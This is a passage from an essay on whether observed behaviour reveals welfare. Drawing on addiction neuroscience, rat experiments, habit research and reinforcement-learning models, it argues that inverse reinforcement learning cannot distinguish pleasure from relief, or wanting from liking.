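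The Happier Lives Institute's *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) discusses where to place the neutral point on a life satisfaction scale. If wellbeing consists in life satisfaction, someone who is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied with life presumably has a wellbeing of zero, which is a reason to place neutral at 5. But this implies that people who report less than 5 have bad lives and that saving them would do harm, and the institute considers 5 arguably too high. Placing neutral at 0 implies that no life could be bad, even one of constant agony, because no one can report a lower number. A neutral point between 0 and 5 allows for bad lives but counts fewer lives as bad than 5 does, though the institute regards any particular choice as arguably ad hoc.

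## Seeking a good and escaping a harm can look the same

The zero point matters for single acts as well as for whole lives. Suppose a kitten leaves one side of a road and settles on the other. It may have gone to enjoy the sun there or to escape the cold where it was. Leyton (2021), in *Why did the kitten cross the road?*, argues that the standard experiments can't distinguish between these motives.

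An act can become more frequent because it brings something, which psychologists call *positive reinforcement*, or because it removes or prevents something, which they call *negative reinforcement*. ("Negative" refers to the subtraction. Punishment makes an act less frequent.) An animal escapes a harm when it ends one already under way, as when a rat presses a lever to switch off the current in the floor. In *active avoidance*, the animal acts before the harm arrives, for example by pressing the lever when a warning light comes on.

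The label depends on what the experimenter changes. Textbooks call it positive reinforcement if the kitten crosses more often after the far side gets warmer, and negative reinforcement if it crosses more often after the near side gets colder. But as Leyton points out, the kitten is approaching the warmer side both times, and most evidence suggests that the difference between two options matters more than the level of either. We should expect this of any agent whose choices stay the same when we add a constant to all its rewards.

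Active avoidance is especially hard to recognise because, when it works, the harm never happens. A rat that presses a lever at every warning light gets no shocks, so the log contains only lights and presses. An observer with only this log might conclude that the rat likes pressing.

An experimenter can sometimes expose the hidden harm by leaving it out. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes animals that received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. Their temperature dropped markedly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days as the animals learned to counteract it when the cue came. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. Measurements from the eighth day alone would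 have given no reason to think that ethanol disturbed them.

### A cycle of need

Suppose an agent is either in need or content. When in need, it can either take a good, which makes it content for one step before the need returns, or wait and stay in need. When content, it has no choice to make. The discount factor is 0.9.

On the pleasure account, taking the good has a reward of 10 and everything else has a reward of 0. An agent that always takes the good is back in need two steps later, so the value $V$ of being in need satisfies

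$$V = 10 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.9^2\, V, \quad \text{which gives} \quad V = \frac{10}{0.19} = 52.63.$$

Waiting for one step and then carrying on as before is worth 0.9 × 52.63 = 47.37. Taking is better by 5.26.

On the relief account, nothing is pleasant. Waiting has a reward of −10, because being in need hurts. Taking has a reward of −9, because most of the relief comes a step later. Contentment has a reward of 0. The value of being in need is now −9/0.19 = −47.37, and the value of waiting is −10 + 0.9 × (−47.37) = −52.63. Taking is again better by 5.26.

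The gaps match because potential shaping and a constant shift turn one account into the other. If the needy state has a potential of 10 and the contented state a potential of 0, shaping changes the rewards of the pleasure account as follows:

- Taking: 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 0
- Waiting: 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1
- Contentment: 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9

Subtracting 9 from each gives −9, −10 and 0, which is the relief account. Neither step affects behaviour, for the reasons given earlier, so we can't tell the accounts apart by watching the agent choose between taking and waiting. The agent's mistakes don't distinguish the accounts either. For instance, a Boltzmann-rational agent with a temperature of 5 takes the good 74 per cent of the time under both.

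The two agents would behave differently if they could leave and leaving were neither pleasant nor unpleasant in itself. The one whose life in need is worth +52.6 would stay, and the one whose life in need is worth −47.4 would leave.

Watching a less patient agent with the same rewards would separate them too. For a discount factor $\gamma$, the gap between taking and waiting is

$$\frac{10}{1+\gamma} \;\text{ on the pleasure account and }\; \frac{1+10\gamma}{1+\gamma} \;\text{ on the relief account.}$$

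These are equal only when $\gamma$ is 0.9. At 0.5 they are 6.67 and 4. Lowering $\gamma$ strengthens the pleasure-seeker's preference, because its reward comes at once, and weakens the relief-seeker's, because most of its relief comes a step later. With $\gamma$ at 0.5 and a temperature of 5, the pleasure-seeker would take the good 79 per cent of the time and the relief-seeker 69 per cent.

From this comparison we can tell when the benefit arrives, but not whether it is a pleasure. If we subtract 10 from every reward on the pleasure account, taking has a reward of 0, and waiting and contentment both have −10. This fits the patient and the impatient agent as well as the original did, but now the agent feels bad except for the moment when it takes the good. Conversely, if we add 10 to every reward on the relief account, the agent never feels worse than neutral.

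| Account | Taking | Waiting | Contentment | Gap at γ = 0.9 | Gap at γ = 0.5 | Value in need at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5.26 | 6.67 | 52.6 |
| Relief | −9 | −10 | 0 | 5.26 | 4 | −47.4 |
| Pleasure, less 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 5.26 | 6.67 | −47.4 |
| Relief, plus 10 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 5.26 | 4 | 52.6 |

An observer who could both watch the impatient agent and offer the patient one an exit could identify the right row. Either test alone would leave two possible rows. The two left by watching the impatient agent differ on whether taking the good is pleasant, while the two left by offering the exit match on that but differ on when the benefit arrives.

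### Reward as the reduction of need

In the example, I simply stipulated what the agent gets from taking the good. Keramati and Gutkin derive it from the state of the body. Each quantity that the body regulates, such as temperature or blood glucose, has a setpoint. The *drive*, $D$, measures how far the body is from its setpoints, and the reward of an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

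$$r = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1}),$$

where $H_t$ is the state of the body at time $t$. They call the theory homeostatic reinforcement learning, because an ordinary learning algorithm then uses this reward to choose actions.

In the model, the drive also rises faster than the distance from the setpoint. If it rises with the square of the distance, food that takes an animal from 10 units below its setpoint to 9 has a reward of 100 − 81 = 19, while the same food has a reward of only 4 − 1 = 3 for an animal that goes from 2 units below to 1. The hungrier animal gets about six times the reward, although it is worse off both before and after eating. In the model, this is why hunger makes animals work harder for food.

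Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that discounts the future and maximises these rewards also minimises its discounted total distance from the setpoints, as measured by the drive. Potential shaping gives a short way to see it. For steps of equal length, we can rewrite the reward as

$$D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1}) \;=\; -(1-\gamma)\,D(H_{t+1}) \;+\; \big[D(H_t) - \gamma D(H_{t+1})\big].$$

The bracketed term is what shaping adds if each state has a potential of $-D$, so it has no effect on behaviour. The remaining reward function contains no positive rewards, only a penalty for each step spent away from the setpoint.

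Suppose the drive in the cycle of need is 10 when the agent is in need and 0 when it is content. If reward is the reduction of drive, taking the good gives a reward of 10, the return of the need gives −10, and being in need has a value of 5.3. If reward is only the penalty, each return to need and each step of waiting gives −1, taking the good gives 0, and being in need has a value of −4.7. The agent behaves identically in both cases. The theory explains well why need makes a good more rewarding, but it does not determine whether satisfying the need feels good or only stops something from feeling bad.

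The same ambiguity affects a model of addiction built on the theory. Rats that can give themselves cocaine for one hour a day keep their intake low and steady. Rats with six hours a day take more and more, until their intake is 200 per cent above that of the first group. *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand et al., 2017) explains this by a rising setpoint. Each infusion quickly raises some internal level, probably one that depends on dopamine, and the level falls as the drug clears. Each infusion also raises the setpoint a little, and abstinence lowers it. Keeping the level at a higher setpoint takes more cocaine, because the body clears more of the drug per hour at higher concentrations. In the paper's simulations, 23 hours without cocaine undo the effect of one hour with it on the setpoint, but 18 hours aren't enough to undo the effect of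 six. The rise and fall balance at about three hours of access a day.

Keramati and colleagues tested a prediction that distinguishes their model from earlier ones. Halfway through a two-hour session, they cut the dose per infusion from 1 mg to 0.125 mg without signalling the change to the 21 rats. In earlier models, rats respond as soon as their drug level falls to the setpoint, so they should simply have settled into a faster rhythm. In the new model, the level swings above and below the setpoint. A rat that gets a weak dose at the bottom of a swing is still below the setpoint, and should take several more doses in quick succession. The first two intervals after the change were significantly shorter than the later ones, as the new model predicted. The model also predicted that rats willing to start at smaller doses would have higher maximum infusion rates, and data from 17 rats supported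 this.

This is good evidence about how rats regulate their intake, but much weaker evidence that they take cocaine to escape distress. In the model, even a rat with little experience of cocaine begins each session far below its setpoint. The pattern of infusions would be the same whether we called that shortfall a painful deficit or a pleasure the rat hasn't had yet.

### Relief and reward in addiction

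In the traditional account of addiction, people first take a drug because it is pleasant and later, once they depend on it, because stopping is unpleasant. A more recent version adds other bad states, such as stress, anxiety and depression. On this view, people choose the drug because they expect it to help, and they expect it to be more valuable when they feel bad.

Robinson and Berridge, who proposed a rival theory in 1993, list several problems with the traditional account in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. People become addicted to cocaine even though it causes only weak withdrawal. People also commonly relapse after detoxification, sometimes months or years after their last dose, when they have no withdrawal left to escape. Pleasure doesn't explain everything either, since nicotine isn't strongly pleasurable. Their theory gives the main role to cues, such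 as the sight of the drug, which can trigger an urge to take it whether or not the person still enjoys it. According to *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (2026), such urges can persist for years after someone stops.

Leyton agrees that withdrawal by itself is a state of low motivation, but says it has two indirect effects. It signals that it is time to get the drug, and it increases the contrast between having the drug and going without. Leyton concludes that the debate about positive and negative reinforcement is "largely semantic and uninformative". That seems fair if we only want to predict whether someone will take the drug. But the difference is more than semantic for the people taking it, because someone who takes a drug to feel normal lives a very different life from someone who takes it to feel wonderful.

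One way researchers have tried to separate the two motives is to change how deprived the animal is. Rats put into heroin withdrawal immediately worked harder for heroin, even though the test delivered none, so they can't have been responding to the effects of new doses. Withdrawal had evidently raised the value they expected from the drug. Other withdrawal experiments have found no such effect, and the results may depend on the drug.

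Even a clear result would not show whether the reward is positive or negative. Doubling every reward doubles the gap between taking heroin and waiting, from 5.26 to 10.53, on both the pleasure account and the relief account. Withdrawal might make going without heroin worse, or it might make heroin more enjoyable, as hunger makes food more enjoyable.

Another approach is to make people feel bad and see whether they want the drug more. In one experiment, smokers learned to earn points for tobacco or for food and then smoked until they wanted no more. Some then went through a procedure designed to improve their mood, and they chose tobacco less often than before. Others went through one designed to lower their mood, and those whose mood fell chose tobacco more often, even though they had just smoked. In a similar experiment, drinkers who read a gloomy statement before each choice chose alcohol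 over food more often, but only if they had said they drank to cope with bad feelings.

These results show that a low mood can change what people choose by changing the value they expect, but the reason is less clear. The choice between tobacco and food depends on how much smokers value each, so those in a low mood may have wanted food less rather than tobacco more. A cigarette might also feel more pleasant by contrast with their bad mood.

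The effect of low mood does not seem to carry over to ordinary drinking either. *The daily association between affect and alcohol use* (Dora, Piccirillo and colleagues, 2023) combined the raw data from 69 studies in which 12,394 people reported their moods and drinking over a total of 353,762 days. People were 5 to 10 per cent less likely to drink when their negative feelings were one standard deviation above their own average, and 16 to 28 per cent more likely to drink when their positive feelings were. People who said they drank to cope did drink more overall, but not particularly on bad days. Of the study's researchers, 38 answered a survey beforehand, and 20 of them had expected more drinking on days with more negative feelings.

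This is strong evidence against the idea that most people drink in response to a bad mood that day. The result held when Dora and colleagues used only moods reported before the first drink, and it was similar in college, community and clinical samples. However, few of the studies concerned people with severe alcohol problems, for whom some relief theories were designed. Active avoidance could also hide the connection, because someone who drinks every evening to prevent a low mood may never report one beforehand. And the link with good moods doesn't show that drinking is pleasant in itself, since people may be cheerful because they are about to see friends who also drink.

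A more promising test is to offer another source of relief. In the cycle of need, we could add a treatment that makes the agent content without supplying the good. On the relief account, the treatment should be as good as taking, since it also gives a reward of −9 now and makes the agent content next. On the pleasure account, its reward is 0, and the agent prefers taking by 10. An agent that ignores the treatment therefore seems to want more than relief. Leyton reports that treatments that do little more than ease withdrawal work poorly, with high rates of illness and death, which counts against the simplest relief theory.

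But the test works only if the treatment provides the same relief as the drug and has no drawbacks of its own. If the treatment is unpleasant enough to have a reward of −19 instead of −9, the agent prefers taking the drug by 10 under the relief account too. For example, a patient may hate going to the clinic, or the treatment may stop the shaking and sweating but not the loneliness that the drug also dulled. It would also be ambiguous if patients accepted the treatment in place of the drug, because the treatment may give them pleasure as well as relief.

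### Looking in the brain

Because seeking a good and escaping a harm can look the same in behaviour, some researchers have looked for signs of relief in brain activity. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *In Cocaine Dependence, Neural Prediction Errors During Loss Avoidance Are Increased*, scanned 22 cocaine-dependent men, once while they were using cocaine as usual and once after at least 72 hours without it. Urine tests confirmed whether they had used it recently. In the scanner, the men repeatedly chose between two options that both lost money. The better option might lose 25 cents three-quarters of the time and 75 cents otherwise, for an average loss of 37.5 cents. A man who has learned this average and loses only 25 cents does 12.5 cents better than expected. That difference is his *prediction error*, which drives learning in models like Q-learning.

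When the men had abstained, their striatum, a region that receives dopamine signals, responded clearly to such positive errors, about as strongly as in 54 men without psychiatric conditions. It showed no significant response when the same men were using cocaine. Men with a stronger response during abstinence also reported more desire for cocaine (correlation 0.70) and had used it for longer (0.64). Wang and colleagues suggest that avoiding bad outcomes becomes more reinforcing during abstinence, and that this may keep people returning to the drug.

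It's a plausible idea, but the experiment supports it only indirectly. The men were avoiding losing money, not withdrawal. After abstaining, their average desire for cocaine was no higher than while using (3.2 compared with 3.4), and they chose the better option less often (63 per cent of the time compared with 74). Rose, Salmeron and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal difference error prediction signal dysregulation in cocaine dependence*, scanned dependent users after a dose of either cocaine or salt water. The users' prediction errors differed from those of healthy people, but the cocaine did not change them.

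Prediction errors, like choices, can be the same whether someone is seeking a gain or avoiding a loss. If we added a dollar to every outcome in the task, the better option would pay 75 cents three-quarters of the time and 25 cents otherwise, for an average of 62.5 cents. Winning 75 cents would then be 12.5 cents better than expected, the same error as for the small loss. Once someone has learned what to expect, we can use the error to tell whether an outcome was better than usual, but not whether it was good. Wang and colleagues used only losses, so they couldn't check whether abstinence would have strengthened the response to unexpected gains just as much.

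Fentanyl, a powerful opioid, produces both euphoria and a very unpleasant withdrawal, so an animal might take it for pleasure or for relief. Chaudun, Python and colleagues (2024), in *Distinct µ-opioid ensembles trigger positive and negative fentanyl reinforcement*, attribute the drug's positive and negative reinforcement to different groups of brain cells. In principle, recordings from the two groups could show which motive was at work in an animal whose behaviour fitted both. But to tell pleasure from relief in the recordings, researchers would need to know how each group's activity relates to what the animal feels.

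### Needs and opportunities

Evolution might provide a clue that choices and brain scans don't. Fraser and Duncan (1998), in *'Pleasures', 'Pains' and Animal Welfare*, propose that pleasant and unpleasant feelings evolved to solve different problems. An action becomes worthwhile when its benefit exceeds its cost, either because the benefit rises or because the cost falls. The benefit rises when, for example, a predator approaches or the animal becomes dehydrated. Fraser and Duncan call this a *need situation* and suggest that unpleasant feelings such as fear and thirst motivate the animal to deal with it. The cost falls when, for example, a young animal is fed and safe enough to play. They call this an *opportunity situation* and suggest that the pleasure of the activity itself motivates the animal.

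An unpleasant feeling should last as long as the need does and grow with the threat, so it can become intense and prolonged, whereas pleasure should come during the activity or shortly afterwards. An animal that can't meet a need should therefore become distressed, while one that misses an opportunity should do something else.

Fraser and Duncan apply this to farm animals. A sow releases milk for only 10 to 20 seconds about once an hour, and a piglet that keeps missing these moments can starve. Piglets shut out of a feed scream and fight, as we would expect if they were in a need situation. Hens about to lay work as hard to reach a nest as they do to reach food after many hours without it, and caged hens that lack a suitable nest site show signs of severe frustration. Well-fed pigs, by contrast, spend a lot of time rooting in fresh straw but show no agitation without it. Hungry sows do become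 disturbed if they can't forage. So rooting seems to be a pleasure for well-fed pigs but a response to need for hungry ones.

This reasoning can reveal more than choices alone because it uses outside information about what the behaviour is for. It also offers some evidence about conditions an animal can't control, where choices reveal nothing. Most animals that don't use burrows or caves have had little control over the brightness of their surroundings, so Fraser and Duncan expect them to have evolved no feeling, good or bad, that would drive them to seek a particular brightness. That argument covers only feelings that evolved to motivate a response. It wouldn't show that a rat in a thunderstorm is calm, because the rat's fear may have evolved for dangers it could run from.

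Fraser and Duncan present the proposal as a hypothesis and support it mainly with common human experience. The hypothesis has exceptions. They accept that mating can be intensely pleasurable, so strong motivation doesn't always indicate a need. An animal may also be agitated because someone has taken away a pleasure it expected. And feelings that evolved in one environment can be a poor guide in another, as when sweet food is always available. Drugs are an extreme case, since natural selection never had the chance to match the feelings they produce to what is good for the animal.

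Eating is the hardest case, because Fraser and Duncan think that it both relieves hunger and gives pleasure, and that the two may sometimes be impossible to separate. They add that the end of pain or fear can itself bring a pleasant sense of relief. The animal-welfare scientist David Mellor, whom *Forensic Use of the Five Domains Model for Assessing Suffering* (2018) quotes, argues instead that correcting hunger, thirst or pain will usually bring an animal to neutral at best. On that view, a keeper who sees a hungry pig eat eagerly has seen its suffering stop. To find out what the pig enjoys, the keeper would have to offer it something it doesn't need, such as fresh straw after the meal.

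## Compulsive pursuit of what is not enjoyed

An agent can work hard for something that gives it neither pleasure nor relief. Standard inverse methods don't allow for this because they assume that an agent's reward determines how much it values its options, and that this value determines what it does. Brain stimulation, addictive drugs and long practice can each make one of these assumptions false.

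### Wanting without liking

In affective neuroscience, "liking" means the pleasure of having a thing and "wanting" means its pull on behaviour. Researchers usually assess liking in animals from characteristic face and mouth movements as they taste something. Dayan (2022), in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, explains that changing dopamine levels strongly affects wanting but leaves these reactions largely unaffected, while opioids alter the reactions. If different brain systems produce wanting and liking, one could occur without the other.

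Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, got rats to seek out an electrified metal rod that gave them painful shocks. They used a virus to make neurons light-sensitive in the central amygdala, a region that helps assign motivational importance to things. Each rat was then put in a box where the rod took up about 2 per cent of the floor, so it was easy to avoid. Whenever the rat came within 2 centimetres of the rod, a laser activated the neurons through an implanted fibre. If the rat touched the rod, it got a shock. Control rats had the same surgery, but their neurons didn't respond to light.

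Over three daily sessions of 20 minutes, the controls averaged 1.75 shocks a day. Rats with light-sensitive neurons of every type averaged 13.9. Rats in which only neurons with the D1 dopamine receptor were light-sensitive averaged 14.5. Some rats would have taken more, but the experimenters ended a session after 20 shocks. Stimulating two other types of neuron did not attract rats to the rod, which they avoided as the controls did.

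The attracted rats also made an effort to reach the rod. When the experimenters put a barrier the size of a shoebox across the middle of the box, the two groups climbed over it and took a shock 12.4 and 9.9 times per session on average, compared with 1.4 for controls. On the fourth day of the main experiment, when the rod was still live but the laser was off, the averages fell to 3.0 shocks in one group and 2.1 in the other. The averages rose to 11.2 and 11.5 on the fifth day, when the laser was on again.

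Several observations count against the possibility that the stimulation dulled the pain. The rats often flinched when they touched the rod, and they began to avoid it almost as soon as the laser stopped. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, also paired the laser with a tone that came before an inescapable shock to the feet. The rats later froze for longer at the tone when the laser accompanied it, which is the opposite of what a painkiller should do. These observations don't measure how the shocks felt, but they make it unlikely that the shocks had become pleasant.

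In the same 2020 study, the laser could also direct rats towards ordinary rewards. Rats could poke their noses into one hole for sucrose or another for an infusion of cocaine. Controls chose the two about equally. By the fourth day, rats chose the reward paired with the laser 87 per cent of the time, whether it was sucrose or cocaine. An observer who saw only the choices would conclude that some rats had a strong taste for sugar and others for cocaine, although the experimenters had determined which reward each rat wanted by pairing it with the laser.

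The rats may have wanted the rod rather than the shock. Warlow and colleagues describe them sniffing the rod closely and sometimes holding back a paw, as though to avoid a shock, before touching it anyway. The researchers therefore distinguish wanting an object that causes pain from wanting the pain itself.

### Was the laser the reward?

A simpler explanation is that the stimulation felt good and the rats accepted the shocks to get it. If so, a standard inverse method would correctly infer a large reward.

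Nguyen and Berridge tested this by letting rats earn the laser, with no rod or shocks, by poking into a hole or touching a metal spout. Many did, some hundreds of times. But 7 of the 19 rats tested in one group and 4 of the 16 in the other didn't work for it at all. Those rats had still taken 14.5 and 13.8 shocks a day, compared with 16.9 and 17.1 for the rats that did work for it. In the 2020 study, only 7 of 29 rats worked reliably for the laser.

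The experimenters also tried a dummy rod that triggered the laser but gave no shock. If the laser were the reward, the rats should have preferred this rod to the live one. Rats in the two groups touched it 18 and 20 times on average, compared with 26 for controls, and the laser made no difference to how often any group touched it. Rats near the live rod could have received the laser without a shock by staying close and not touching it, but none of them did.

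The laser probably had some appeal of its own. On the fifth day, rats that worked for it took 15.9 and 15.4 shocks in the two groups, while those that didn't took 9.7 and 8.5. Neither difference was statistically significant, but only 11 rats didn't work for the laser, so the tests could easily have missed a real effect. Still, the laser's appeal can't explain why rats that ignored it when it came alone took shocks. Nguyen and Berridge suggest that the stimulation creates strong wanting only when something emotionally significant, whether pleasant or moderately unpleasant, activates the brain's motivational circuits at the same time.

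Suppose an observer divides the sessions into moments at which a rat can touch the rod or stay away. Suppose also that the rat touches it 80 per cent of the time on the four days with the laser and 10 per cent of the time on the day without. If the observer doesn't know about the laser, they see the same rod in the same box every day, and a rat that touches it 66 per cent of the time overall. By the softmax formula at a temperature of 1, touching has a reward 0.7 higher than staying away. The observer concludes that the rat mildly enjoys electric shocks and that its low rate of touching on the fourth day was due to chance.

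An observer who knows about the laser finds that touching is worth 1.4 more than staying away when the laser is on and 2.2 less when it is off. The natural interpretation is that the shock is worth −2.2 and the laser 3.6, but then a rat should touch a harmless dummy rod far more often when touching it brings the laser, and real rats don't. To fit that behaviour as well, the observer has to assign the reward to the combination of laser and shock, which is always possible because a reward function can give any number to any state. The resulting reward function predicts the rat's behaviour very well, and it implies that the shocks are good for the rat whenever the laser is on.

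Seeing the laser therefore improves the observer's predictions without correcting the mistake about the rat's welfare. To correct it, the observer would have to consider the possibility that the laser changed how the rat chooses rather than what is good for it, and the standard behavioural models don't include that possibility.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens outside the laboratory. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) argues that liking something and being willing to act to get it are normally very closely related, except in overlearned behaviour. If so, inferring pleasure from pursuit is usually safe. Nguyen and Berridge think addiction may gradually produce a similar separation between pursuit and enjoyment in vulnerable people. They also mention an experiment in which people who had said they would pay to avoid an electric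 shock were left alone for 15 minutes with a button that delivered one. Several pressed it once or twice, and one pressed it 190 times. Boredom may explain the first few presses, but it is less clear what that person gained from the rest.

### A learning signal that never reaches zero

The rats' attraction to the rod rose and fell with the laser. An influential model of addiction describes an attraction that instead builds up through learning, dose by dose.

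Many neuroscientists think that brief bursts of dopamine carry the prediction error. As an animal learns to expect a natural reward, the error shrinks to zero and learning stops. Cocaine and some other drugs raise dopamine directly, however well the animal predicted them. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, modelled this by adding a term $D$ to the prediction error that learning can't cancel:

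$$\delta = \max\Big\{\gamma^{d}\big[R(s') + V(s')\big] - V(s) + D,\;\; D\Big\}, \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta.$$

Here $s$ is the state that leads to the drug, $s'$ is the state in which the agent receives it, and $d$ is the delay between them. $R$ is an ordinary reward, $V$ is the learned value and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If $D$ is zero and the outcome is no worse than expected, this is the usual rule.

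Redish gave the drug an ordinary reward of 1 and set $D$ to 0.025. Suppose that food also has a reward of 1, that nothing of value follows either outcome, that there is no delay, and that the learning rate is 0.1. The first dose produces an error of 1.025, so the drug's learned value rises to 0.1025. The second produces an error of 1 − 0.1025 + 0.025 = 0.9225, which raises the value to 0.195. Food follows almost the same path at first:

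| Times received | Learned value of food | Learned value of drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.103 |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.195 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.278 |
| 36 | 0.977 | 1.002 |
| 436 | 1.000 | 2.002 |
| 836 | 1.000 | 3.002 |

Once the drug's value passes 1, the error stays at 0.025, so every dose raises the value by another 0.0025. The growth depends on the second term inside the brackets, which keeps the error from falling below $D$. Without that term, the drug's value would settle at 1.025, as it would if the drug were a slightly better reward than food.

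After 836 doses, an agent with a temperature of 1 would choose the drug over food 88 per cent of the time. A standard inverse method would infer that the drug's reward is higher by 2, although the ordinary rewards of the drug and the food are equal. Even counting the extra dopamine as a reward, the true gap is only 0.025. The agent would also usually turn down a better food with a reward of 2.5. Someone who observed the agent from the start would see the drug's inferred reward keep rising and might mistake this for an acquired taste.

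Nothing in the model represents pleasure. Redish says that the prediction error isn't pleasure and that the learned value resembles wanting more than liking. The model also allows an addict to respond to incentives, by choosing a large enough alternative reward over the drug or by using less when the drug's price rises. In the simulations, though, demand for the drug fell only about half as steeply with price as demand for natural rewards.

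### Evidence on the model

The model makes the distinctive prediction that *blocking* should not occur with a drug that always produces a positive error. In blocking, an animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone later added to the light, because it already expects the food. With such a drug in place of food, the animal should learn about the tone anyway. *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus* (Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler, 2007) tested this prediction, and later reviewers count blocking with addictive drugs as evidence against the model.

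Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*, tested the central claim more directly. If the drug's value keeps growing, dopamine neurons should respond more strongly to a signal for the drug than to one for a natural reward. The researchers taught rats that one sound meant sucrose and another meant an infusion of remifentanil, a fast-acting opioid. The rats worked harder for the drug than for sucrose, but the responses of 21 recorded dopamine neurons to the two sounds didn't differ significantly.

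In a second experiment, one sound signalled water and another signalled water plus the drug. The neurons responded slightly more to the drug's sound, but this was just as true in rats that received salt water instead of the drug. In the drug-exposed rats, the neurons responded more strongly to nearly everything, including plain water. Lehmann and colleagues propose that opioids increase the dopamine system's response to rewards and signals in general. This would also fit the finding that animals offered a free choice often prefer food to drugs, which is hard to reconcile with a model in which the drug's value eventually exceeds that of everything else.

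These results are strong evidence against runaway value in rats on opioids. They are less decisive for cocaine, which Redish based his assumptions on and which affects dopamine differently. In its favour, Redish's model correctly implied that trained rats would show a burst of dopamine both at the signal for cocaine and at the cocaine itself, as an earlier experiment had found.

Redish thought it highly unlikely that value grows without limit. In a variant of the model, each dose makes dopamine 1 per cent less effective, which keeps all values finite and leaves the other results much the same. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (2026) describes more recent work from the same group that is not limited to drug-induced errors. On this account, any condition that keeps prediction errors large or volatile can make an agent give too much weight to salient cues and too little to drawbacks.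 An observer who took such an agent's learned values for its rewards would make the same kind of mistake.

### Habit

An agent can also keep doing something after the outcome has lost its value, as the Q-learning rat did when its lever stopped working. Psychologists call an action *goal-directed* if it depends on what outcome the agent currently expects and how much the agent values that outcome. A *habit* is a response that a situation triggers regardless of the value of the outcome.

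The standard way to tell habits from goal-directed actions is the outcome-devaluation test. An experimenter first trains a rat to press a lever for a food, then makes the food less attractive by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with sickness. Finally, the rat gets the lever again, but pressing it produces nothing. The experimenter withholds the food because a rat that received it could learn during the test that it no longer wanted it. If the rat presses less than before, it must be using what it knows about the outcome. If it presses as much as before, the pressing is a habit.

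Without the devaluation, an observer could easily mistake one for the other. If the food now makes the rat sick but the rat presses as often as before, the observer infers the same reward for pressing. The observer can tell that something is wrong only if they know from another source that the food has lost its value.

*Carrots and sticks fail to change behavior in cocaine addiction* (reprinted with explanatory notes in Science in the Classroom's *How cocaine addiction can change the brain*) applied the test to 72 people dependent on cocaine and 53 people with no history of drug or alcohol abuse. In the reward task, participants learned which response to each of several animal pictures earned points towards money. The researchers then told them that some outcomes no longer earned anything, and asked them to respond only to the pictures that still led to points.

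The two groups responded about equally often to the pictures that still earned a reward. But the cocaine users responded much more often than the other group to the pictures that no longer did, a difference of 4.7 standard errors. Inverse reinforcement learning would infer that the cocaine users still wanted the worthless outcomes.

In the other task, people could avoid an electric shock to one wrist by quickly pressing a pedal on the same side. The users avoided fewer shocks than the controls, even after extra training, but their skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal, rose as much as the controls' did at the warning signal. When the researchers disconnected one wrist from the shock machine and told participants that it was safe, the users were no more likely than the controls to keep pressing the pedal on that side. The users therefore showed a habit when working for rewards but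 not when avoiding shocks. A standard method could overestimate how much they wanted the rewards and underestimate how much they feared the shocks.

Habit isn't the only possible explanation for the results of the reward task. The users had learned the task less well, and did worse when asked directly which response led to a valuable outcome, so some may have responded to the wrong pictures because they didn't know which ones still earned rewards. Cocaine addiction explained about 13 per cent of the variation in habitual responding. Adding other factors, chiefly poor learning and stressful life events, raised the share explained to 31 per cent. The researchers accept that the result could reflect weak goal-directed control rather than strong habits.

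The task also used points, not cocaine. When researchers have devalued the drug itself, people have mostly responded as goal-directed agents would. *Relative expected value of drugs versus competing rewards underpins vulnerability* reviews experiments that used satiety, a bad taste or health warnings to make a drug less attractive. People then chose it less often, even in tests where they received nothing. Four of the studies checked whether more dependent people were less sensitive to the change, as the habit theory predicts, and none found that they were.

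Findings in rats are mixed. *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation* (LeBlanc, Maidment and Ostlund, 2013) found that cocaine both promoted habits and made reward cues more motivating, so the two mechanisms can operate together. But in *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, which used a task designed to discourage habits, rats exposed to cocaine responded normally to devaluation. Punishment tends to suppress ordinary habits, but *Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats* links continued cocaine use despite shocks to habits that punishment does not suppress.

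Even a choice against a drug can be habitual. The rats in *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting* preferred saccharin, a sweetener, to cocaine. They kept pressing more for saccharin than for cocaine even after the experimenters had let them drink their fill of saccharin or had paired it with sickness. They presumably came to choose saccharin because they liked it better, but their choices were no longer evidence that they did. An observer therefore can't ignore habit just because a subject isn't addicted.

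### Two systems in one agent

If we know that an agent's choices don't always serve its goals, we can try to build this into the behavioural model. *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* (2019) does so for an agent with two reward functions. System 1 is fast and automatic, while system 2 deliberates and can overrule system 1, but incurs a penalty when it does.

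The paper's example is a dieter choosing between a doughnut and a kale smoothie. System 1 assigns the doughnut a reward of 1 and the kale 0, while system 2 assigns them −1 and 1. The dieter maximises system 2's reward minus the cost of self-control, which is $\psi$ times the system 1 reward given up. The doughnut is therefore worth −1, since choosing it takes no self-control, and the kale is worth $1 - \psi$. If $\psi$ is more than 2, the dieter eats the doughnut.

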